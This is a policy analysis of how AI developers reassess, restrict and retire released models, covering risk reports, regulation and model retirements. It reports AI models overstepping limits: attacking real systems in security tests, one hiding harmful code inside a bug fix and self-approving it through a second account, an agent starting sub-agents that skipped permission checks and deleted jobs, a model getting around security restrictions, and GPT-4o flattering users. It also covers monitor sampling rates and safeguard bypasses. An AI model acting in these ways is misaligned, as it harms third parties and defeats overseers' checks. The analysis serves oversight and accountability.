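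Anthropic can cover a model in this way without retesting it, because the policy sets no age limit for test results and lets the company assess similar models as a group. For example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a single argument about automated research that Anthropic made in February 2026 for "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model".

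This saves a lot of work and is reasonable when the risk depends only on capability, but it works less well when safeguards also affect the risk. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to invited organisations, has the same weights as the publicly available Claude Fable 5, but Fable 5 has broader filters. A ranking by capability would rate them equally, although they pose different risks of misuse.

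Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Neither requirement covers an old public model that has become more dangerous. Anthropic published its latest Risk Report on August 14, 2026, with coverage up to July 15, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. If a problem with an old public model began on July 16, Anthropic could wait seven months under the policy before describing it in a Risk Report.

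Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests each new frontier model before release. It reassesses an existing model if a significant change in how it offers the model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, means that earlier reports on capabilities and safeguards no longer reasonably apply. The framework sets no interval for retesting a model that hasn't changed.

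When Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 version, the company assesses a new frontier model at its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It stops when it retires the model or deploys a more capable one, so these assessments can end while many people still use the model.

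| Developer | What it reassesses | When | Older, unchanged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capabilities, behaviour, safeguards and remaining risk | Every 3–6 months, and after some large gains in capability | Covered, though possibly with old test results |
| OpenAI | Capabilities and safeguards | After a significant change | No fixed interval |
| Google DeepMind | Risks from new versions | After a material gain in capability | Covered only if a new version appears |

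### Anthropic's report of August 2026

Anthropic's second Risk Report is the fullest published example of a reassessment. The 186-page report describes the risks as of July 15, 2026, and covers Anthropic's public models and two internal ones, called Model 1 and Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of one major risk but still considered the risks of the most serious harms low.

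*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, summarises the conclusions about the four threats in the company's policy.

| Threat | Conclusion in August | Main reason for a change or for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A model acts against its developer's intentions where the stakes are high (misalignment) | Low, up from very low | Models attacked real targets during security tests |
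| Models automate research | Low, with less confidence | Models now do too well on the best tests for these to measure further progress |
| Models help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Worse than Anthropic had concluded earlier | Filters had been off for some users |
| Models help experts create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Low | Substantial uncertainty |

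The four threats don't include cyberattacks, although incidents during security tests caused the best-known change in the ratings. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) finds this omission odd.

CoBench, one of the measures in the report, tests whether a model could replace Anthropic's researchers. According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic单季收入破百亿，比Mythos 5还强的模型又曝光* (2026), it consists of 449 real problems from the company's research. For each problem, the model gets only the code and documents that existed at the time and must find the cause that engineers later discovered. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85 per cent.

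| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

With 449 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Mythos 5 may have scored below the older Mythos Preview by chance, but Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is too large to be chance. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 is only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. The two measures differ on how big an advance Model 2 is, so Anthropic has to judge which matters more for a particular risk.

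#### Why the misalignment rating rose

The rise came mainly from tests that AISI, the British government institute, ran between July 25 and 28. AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. It deliberately gave them internet access, and Mythos 5 was running without its normal safeguards. In 10 runs, models took unauthorised action against real targets. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

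In the most serious case, the model tried to insert harmful code into a public software project. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to approve the change.

These tests took place after the coverage date. Anthropic's policy allows it to include later information but doesn't guarantee that this information will be complete, and the company had not yet seen the transcripts when it published the report. With a strict cut-off, the rating would have stayed at "very low" even though the report came out two weeks after the incident.

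Anthropic acknowledged that its formal arguments probably still supported "very low" and raised the rating as a precaution. Those arguments divide misalignment into types, according to whether Anthropic already knows about the problem and how widely it occurs. For each type:

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Suppose a certain kind of misalignment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring and would cause $100 billion of harm, and safeguards would prevent 90 per cent of it. The expected harm is $10 million. If an incident shows that the safeguards would prevent only half of the harm, the expected harm rises to $50 million, even though the model hasn't changed. thezvi accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities in it. He agrees with the higher rating because so much is uncertain.

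Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as copying itself to outside computers or corrupting the training data of later models, and argues that the list is sufficient. thezvi is less convinced. He replies that defences against these eight dangers are weak evidence of protection against an unexpected one, because the company chose the defences with those eight in mind.

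#### Why an earlier conclusion changed

Scheduled reviews can miss problems, as the changed conclusion about known kinds of weapons shows. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for contractors who rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged roughly 133 million messages with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious matter in the report.

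Anthropic later used another Claude model to search the stored conversations. The model flagged 62 that weren't part of authorised safety tests, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. Anthropic also argues that someone would need weeks of repeated help to make such a weapon. These findings are reassuring about what happened, but Anthropic had published its first Risk Report in February 2026 without noticing that the filters were off. Repeating an assessment every few months won't catch such a gap if each assessment assumes the safeguards are running.

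#### What Anthropic leaves to judgement

The February and August ratings aren't directly comparable because Anthropic changed some of the definitions in between, so a rating could stay the same even if the risk changed. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for new kinds of weapons. The threshold now depends on whether a model can replace the rare human experts needed to develop them, but thezvi worries that this ignores other ways to reach the same result.

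In most cases, Anthropic also decides whether an outsider reviews the report. Its policy requires an external review only if a report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's separate oversight body, can request a review at other times but had not done so for the August report.

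In an external review, METR read the February report's section on automated research, along with non-public material from Anthropic, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

In another review, METR (2026) assessed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Developers can only get this kind of evidence after release, and it grows with time.

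A record with no known incidents is stronger evidence of a low incident rate if people would notice most incidents. If nobody notices an incident in 1,000 tasks, and people would notice every one, the true rate is probably below about 0.3 per cent. If they would notice only one in ten, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent.

### Legal duties after release

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to large developers of frontier models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that the code and SB 53 both require developers to have a safety framework. Developers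 must publish the framework under SB 53, while signatories of the code must submit it to the EU's AI Office.

| | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's framework | Review at least every 12 months | Review at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with reasons |
| A model already in use | Run light tests at set trigger points, monitor the model, and update its risk report if the case for its safety no longer holds | Publish a new report if the company releases a substantially modified version |
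| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) | $1 million per violation |

The EU code comes close to what Anderljung and colleagues proposed. A company can set its trigger points by time, by the computation a model uses or by the tools it has. The company must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, but it can skip the update if a model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed. The company could therefore skip an update on an unchanged model even if its users had become more dangerous, though it would still have to act if that undermined its case for the model's safety.

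SB 53 sets no deadline for companies to retest public models they haven't modified. It does require them to summarize, normally every three months, the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. A company can also be fined for breaking its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine of $1 million is small for the largest companies. Anthropic took in that much about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026, based on preliminary revenue figures that 凤凰网 reported.

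### Methods for keeping an assessment up to date

| Method | Inputs | Output | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | The same tasks, run on each snapshot | Scores that people can compare | Developers, mainly on new models |
| Monitoring of use | Requests, answers and actions | Suspicious cases and patterns | Developers that host their models |
| Incident reporting | An account of what went wrong, with logs | A cause, a repair and sometimes a new risk rating | Developers; the EU code and SB 53 require some reports |
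| Updated safety cases | A written argument, with limits for its main assumptions | A decision to keep or reopen the argument | Developers in part, mostly without automatic limits |
| Expiring authorisations | An end date and a list of evidence for renewal | Renewal, or an end to permission | None of the three developers above |

**Fixed tests** work best when the developer also keeps the scaffolding fixed. If an unchanged snapshot then scores lower than before by more than chance would explain, the likely cause is a fault in the hardware or software running it. To find new capability in an old model, the developer also needs a second run of the same tasks with the best current scaffolding.

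**Monitoring how people use a model** can reveal things that no tester thought of. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a method in which one model condenses each exchange into a few hundred tokens, and another step combines hundreds of these summaries into a description of how people are using the system. Anthropic does this because a series of requests may be visibly harmful even if each request looks harmless. For the same reason, the company plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. It says it has caught several attacks on its customers only by comparing many requests over time.

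In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. For each case, it tries to estimate how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of the attackers' work. A developer could use such estimates to judge whether an old model's marginal risk has changed, but the estimates depend on a guess about what the same attackers would have achieved without AI.

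A monitor can only detect problems in the traffic it checks. The next table shows how much of its internal traffic Anthropic checks, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The last column assumes that the monitor picks actions to check at random and independently.

| Internal traffic | Share checked | Chance of examining at least one of 100 similar actions |
|---|---|---|
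| High-impact actions by common programming agents | 25% | Almost 100% |
| Other API traffic with tools | 0.2% | 18% |
| Everything else | 0.02% | 2% |

The security incidents behind the higher misalignment rating all occurred in the traffic that Anthropic checked at a rate of 0.2 per cent. The monitors did not cover some agents at all. In one case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the normal permission checks, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this because it has no record of what the agent did.

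**Incident reporting** can lead developers to problems in models they had already assessed. After the incidents at OpenAI in July 2026, Anthropic searched its past tests. It found that models had had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and had broken into real systems in three incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a wrong setting in another organisation's test environment and says it is analysing the incidents in depth. Its earlier checks had missed them, so without the incidents at OpenAI it might have learned of them much later or never.

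Outsiders have to trust the company's account unless they can see the evidence. Anthropic said its normal safeguards would have prevented the behaviour in those three incidents. This claim matters to customers because Anthropic had switched off the safeguards for those tests, so the incidents don't show directly what its ordinary products would do. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, replied in a letter that nobody outside the company could evaluate the claim while it withheld the logs. He also complained that Anthropic had mentioned follow-up experiments without giving their results.

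**Updated safety cases** link an assessment to numbers that people can keep checking. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three common kinds of argument: that the model can't do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model is unlikely to try. They also recommend pairing an indicator of the danger with an indicator of the safeguard, so that if the danger reaches a set level, the safeguard must meet a required level too.

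Suppose a developer decides that once a model scores 60 per cent on a biology test, its filters must stop 95 per cent of simulated attacks. At release, the model scores 55 per cent and the filters stop 92 per cent, which is acceptable. A year later, new scaffolding raises the score to 64 per cent, so filters that still stop 92 per cent of attacks are no longer enough. The developer must improve the filters, restrict the model or produce a different argument for its safety.

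In its August report, Anthropic divides its argument about misalignment into numbered claims. It acknowledges that many of them would fail if the first were false, which is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Readers can therefore see which conclusions to reconsider if new evidence appears. However, Anthropic gives its overall ratings in words, so people can disagree about how much evidence it would take to change them.

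**Expiring authorisations** would require a developer to withdraw a model or restrict its use unless the developer renewed the evidence for it within a set period, such as six months. At present, a model normally stays in use until someone decides to withdraw it. Srivastava and Sah's formula for decaying confidence could set the length of the authorisation.

Anthropic's Risk Reports resemble this system, but its policy doesn't require it to withdraw a model if a report is late. The main drawback of automatic withdrawal is that customers could lose a safe product because paperwork was late. Developers might also rush their tests to meet the deadline, as Anthropic says happened with its three-month interval. A short grace period with tighter limits on use would reduce both problems, though it would let a dangerous model run for longer.

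### Independent grading of the policies

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

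Several of the weaknesses affect reassessment. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, so they could keep retesting for the same few dangers while a new one grew. All scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept. Without such a limit, no one can say whether a reported rise in a model's risk has made it too high. Companies also often write that they "may consider" an important step such as a pause, which makes it hard to tell whether they have kept their word.

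Some companies have weakened their commitments without clear justification. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell a sensible change from a retreat unless the company publishes a record of its changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic publishes such a record, so readers can see that it doubled its testing interval and judge its explanation.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They graded whether commitments existed, not how good they were. Their work also predates Anthropic's first Risk Report, so the 34 per cent score does not reflect it.

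A company could also reply that it does more internally than its published documents show, and Stelling and colleagues accept that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. Some evidence supports this reply. Anthropic gave METR the passages it had removed from the public version of its pilot risk report (Anthropic, 2025). Its August 2026 report also omits specific weaknesses in the company's monitoring, to keep them out of search engines and training data. At least 200 employees must receive the full text of each Risk Report.

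But the unpublished work isn't always enough. METR had seen non-public material when it found the February argument about automated research inadequate. Practice can also be worse than the documents suggest. Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors for eleven months, and a grader who had read only the published policy would have given the company credit for them throughout.

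## When to update, restrict or retire a model

A developer that finds a problem in a released model can leave the model alone, update it, restrict it or withdraw it. Acting costs money and may take a useful product away from honest customers, but waiting does harm if errors or misuse are increasing. The developer should act once waiting longer would be worse than acting.

### How often to renew a model that slowly gets worse

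*Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) studies how an insurer could cover the harm caused by software that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a breast scan needs a closer look. The software gets worse as conditions change, so the risk of very large losses grows. Retraining at each contract renewal restores the original quality, and the paper examines how long to wait between renewals.

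Suppose a renewal costs C and the company renews every T months. In between, the cost of carrying the extra risk starts at zero and grows by s every month, so it averages half of its final level:

average monthly cost = C ÷ T + s × T ÷ 2

Longer intervals spread the cost of renewal over more months but let more risk build up. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives a simple rule:

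best interval = √(2C ÷ s)

If a renewal costs $80,000 and the monthly cost of the extra risk rises by $10,000 every month, the best interval between renewals is √(160,000 ÷ 10,000) = √16 = 4 months.

| Interval | Renewal, per month | Extra risk, per month | Total, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 months | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 8 months | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
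| 12 months | $6,667 | $60,000 | $66,667 |

Renewing twice as often or half as often as the rule recommends raises the total by only 25 per cent, so rough estimates of C and s are good enough.

If the cost of extra risk keeps rising, but not at a constant rate, the company should renew when the current month's cost reaches the average monthly cost so far, including the cost of renewal. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki apply this version to simulated breast-screening software. The best interval between renewals is about 25 months if the software's ability to tell healthy from sick patients decays at 10 per cent a year, and 11.5 months if it decays at 60 per cent a year.

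The study also tests a cheaper repair, adjusting how suspicious a scan must look before the software flags it. For patients who already had symptoms, this lengthened the best interval between retrainings from 32 months to 46.5 when decay was slow. When decay was fast, the extra risk never built up enough to justify the cost of retraining. But only retraining brought the risk back to its original level.

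The decay rates are assumptions, and the software does one narrow job. For a general-purpose model, s would be little more than a guess, because most measurements of ageing come from small predictive models. Replacing a language model also doesn't simply restore its original quality, because its successor behaves differently in many ways.

### Why the rule fails when losses jump

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume that conditions don't change abruptly during a contract. Suppose instead that somebody posts a way to bypass a model's filters, and monthly losses jump from zero to $100,000. An $80,000 repair would pay for itself in 24 days. If the jump comes the day after a scheduled renewal, a company that waits four months for the next one loses about $400,000. A company on the same schedule whose model never has a problem spends $80,000 every four months on repairs it doesn't need.

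The rule can still be useful for jumps that nobody notices between reviews. If such a jump has a 10 per cent chance of happening each month, the expected monthly loss is about $10,000 after one month and $19,000 after two. This is close to the steady rise in the earlier example, so an $80,000 review is again worthwhile about every four months.

When a company does notice a jump, it should ignore the calendar and make a direct comparison:

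act now if: harm expected while waiting > extra cost of acting now instead of later

That cost depends heavily on what the company does, because a complete shutdown is only one of its options.

### Measures short of a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible responses to a dangerous model into five kinds.

| Kind of measure | Examples | What honest customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Ban known offenders, or admit only approved customers | Access, if the company bans them by mistake or hasn't approved them |
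| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | Speed |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter dangerous outputs, or stop customers from fine-tuning the model | Some features, and harmless answers that the filter blocks |
| Restrict uses | Forbid use in self-driving cars, or stop the model from browsing the web | Products that depend on those uses |
| Shut the model down | Withdraw it from sale, switch off its computers or delete it | Everything |

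A company can combine these measures, for example by filtering the model's outputs for the public but not for approved security researchers. The next table compares some options for a hypothetical model that criminals use for fraud.

| Measure | Fraud that continues, per month | Loss to honest customers, per month | Total, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Ban known offenders | $400,000 | $5,000 | $405,000 |
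| Filter one kind of request | $100,000 | $60,000 | $160,000 |
| Shut the model down | $0 | $900,000 | $900,000 |

The filter is the best choice, and a shutdown would be worse than doing nothing. If the fraud were ten times larger, the filter's total would be $1.06 million and a shutdown would be the cheapest option. This comparison assumes that the criminals have no substitute for the model. If they would commit most of the same fraud with another one, a shutdown would prevent much less.

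O'Brien and colleagues also imagine a case in which only a full withdrawal works. The weights of another company's model leak, and attackers use that model to write prompts that get past the developer's filters faster than the developer can repair them. The developer considers keeping access open to approved customers, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model completely. It then uses a copy of the leaked model to train better defences, tests the result and restores access.

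Shutting down a model does more harm as more customers depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products relied on either. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or power companies use could lead to deaths. The researchers therefore recommend that developers reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model, and arrange for customers that run critical services to fall back on a simpler system or human staff.

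### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic restricted Claude Fable 5 from its release on June 9, 2026, using filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions. Three days after the release, Fable 5 and its less filtered counterpart, Mythos 5, went offline.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Action |
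|---|---|---|
| June 12 | US Commerce Department | Bars foreign nationals from both models unless they have a licence |
| June 12 | Anthropic | Disables both models for everyone |
| Late June | US government | Lets selected US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | US Commerce Department | Lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic | Restores Fable 5 worldwide, and Mythos 5 for approved US organisations |

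The government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, which describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind, says a US official confirmed that it concerned foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore shut off access for all users, including the American customers the order didn't cover.

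The US government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger from Fable 5. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government claimed a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence. It describes the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix the faults, and says that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same faults.

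Anthropic was in effect arguing that Fable 5's marginal risk was close to zero. If that was right, the suspension prevented very little harm, but the company had an obvious interest in making that argument. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that both models returned with additional security limits. NDTV Profit reports that neither side detailed the technical changes behind the reversal, so it is hard to judge whether the 19-day suspension was worthwhile.

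The disruption to customers was probably smaller than it would have been a year later. They had only had three days to build products on Fable 5, and Anthropic's other models remained available.

### How long developers keep models available

Most withdrawals are planned months ahead. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 in its API on December 11, 2026, six months after it gave notice. The next table shows how long several models stay available in the API, counted from the snapshot date, which is usually close to the release date. This service life ends on a date the developer chooses, unlike the lifespan measured from a model's use.

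| Model | Snapshot date | API shutdown | Service life |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 18, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29.9 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 21.0 months |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 19.8 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16.1 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 17, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | 12.5 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22.2 months |
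| Claude Haiku 3 | March 7, 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 25.4 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 19, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12.0 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12.0 months |

Newer models seem to have shorter service lives, but the table exaggerates the trend. It includes a model from 2025 or 2026 only if the developer has already set a shutdown date, so it leaves out recent models that stay in service longer. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, came out in October 2025, and Anthropic still listed it as active in early November 2026.

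Customers can plan around the earliest retirement date that Anthropic publishes for each active model. This date is usually about a year after release. For Fable 5, it is June 9, 2027, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. These dates have predicted actual retirements well. Anthropic had promised to keep Opus 4.1 until at least August 5, 2026, and retired it that day. It retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 about a month after their earliest dates, and will retire Sonnet 4.5 two months after its earliest date.

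Anthropic has been giving customers less notice before it retires models. It gave 189 days' notice for Opus 3, but only 60 to 62 days, barely more than the minimum it promises, for every retirement it announced between January and September 2026.

OpenAI can give less than the promised six months' notice if safety or compliance requires it. But on October 14, 2026, it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and its schedule doesn't give a safety or compliance reason. A thread title on OpenAI's developer forum describes this as a shutdown "without required notice".

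These promises cover the API, but OpenAI often removes models from ChatGPT much earlier. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, four months after the model's snapshot date, but will keep it in the API until April 2027.

### What people lose when a model is retired

Software that relies on a retired model stops working unless its owner switches to another model, and the software may behave differently after the switch. Developers on OpenAI's forum have asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there is a replacement that behaves the same way, and one feared that losing an image model would change the look of a game.

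Customers who paid to fine-tune a model lose their version when OpenAI shuts down the original. They may be unable to fine-tune a replacement, because from January 6, 2027, existing customers can no longer start training jobs on OpenAI's self-service platform. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated computing capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown date.

Researchers can't repeat an experiment on a model they can no longer run. In October 2026, a forum user was looking for archived outputs and test results from a 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5. Archived outputs can help researchers check a published result, but researchers need the model itself to answer new questions about it.

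Husom, Nylund and Prillard (2026) argue in *Wasted large language models* that retiring models also harms the environment. Training a model takes a lot of energy, and the file never wears out, so they consider deprecation arguably the greatest barrier to reusing models. If a model answers two years' worth of requests instead of one, the training energy per answer is halved. They also expect software to be more stable if models are replaced less often. But keeping an old model saves energy only if developers train fewer new ones as a result, and Husom and colleagues doubt that companies will do so while capabilities are improving so fast.

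### Users attached to GPT-4o and GPT-5.6

OpenAI has retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. It first removed the model in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after they complained. OpenAI (2026) says some of them had needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026). On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, which gave users 15 days' notice.

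The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimates that this could be about 100,000 people. If the percentage is of all ChatGPT users, it understates demand among subscribers, because people on the free plan couldn't choose the model.

Some of these users had formed an emotional bond with GPT-4o. Fortune reports that they found GPT-5.2 a poor substitute, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that discourage such relationships. The quality they valued may also have been dangerous. VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that GPT-4o was especially likely to flatter people and reinforce their delusions, and that the campaign to save it was a sign of the problem. But people can also campaign for a product because it is good, so the campaign alone is weak evidence of harm.

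The planned retirement of GPT-5.6 has brought similar complaints. It will leave ChatGPT on December 23, 2026, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), less than six months after its general release. Some users prefer its writing to that of GPT-6, and one calls it the only model usable for cybersecurity research. These few social media comments don't show how many users agree, but they illustrate how a newer model can be better on average and still worse for a particular job.

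### Preserving the weights

A developer that keeps a retired model's weights can bring the model back if retiring it turns out to be a mistake. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models, and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Until it does, keeping the weights doesn't help customers whose software stopped working when a model was retired, or researchers who hadn't finished their experiments on it.

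Anthropic also records "retirement interviews", structured conversations meant to learn a model's perspective on its own retirement. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic gives potential risks to the models' welfare as one reason for its deprecation commitments, alongside the costs to users and researchers.

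If a developer withdraws a model because it is dangerous but keeps the weights, somebody could still steal them. Destroying the model completely, one of the measures O'Brien and colleagues list, would remove this risk, but the developer could then never study what went wrong or restore the model with better safeguards.

### Do developers retire models because of their risk?

Developers mostly cite capacity and demand as their reasons for retiring models. Anthropic also cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. In November 2026, OpenAI said it would "generally continue to retire models that are two generations back", which it said frees computing power for its more capable models. Both companies describe their newer models as safer, but neither company's retirement schedule includes a risk measurement for any model.

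It is reasonable to retire a model that few people use. If a model costs $2 million a month to keep running regardless of how many people use it, that is 20 cents per user with 10 million users, but $20 per user with 100,000. The developer also has to test, monitor and support every model it offers, as eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* points out. Retiring one can therefore reduce risk by letting safety staff concentrate on the others.

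The timing of retirements also suggests that measured risk plays a small part in them. Anthropic sets an earliest retirement date long before it can know whether a model will become more dangerous, and OpenAI's general rule depends on how many newer generations it has released. GPT-4o is the most plausible exception, because people had raised a specific concern about its safety. But OpenAI's published case for retiring it relied on low use, and the company had restored the model a few months earlier. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o in the API for another eleven months, which could fit either a safety or a low-use explanation, since emotional attachment is mainly a problem in a chat app.

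In the recent cases where risk was the stated reason, the response was fast and temporary. OpenAI paused its experimental long-running model after the model got around security restrictions, and the government's order took Fable 5 offline within hours. Both models came back within weeks with stronger safeguards. Developers may also consider risk privately when they choose retirement dates, but outsiders can't tell how much it affects their decisions. A developer could make this clearer by publishing a model's remaining use, the cost of keeping it and its latest risk assessment with each retirement notice.
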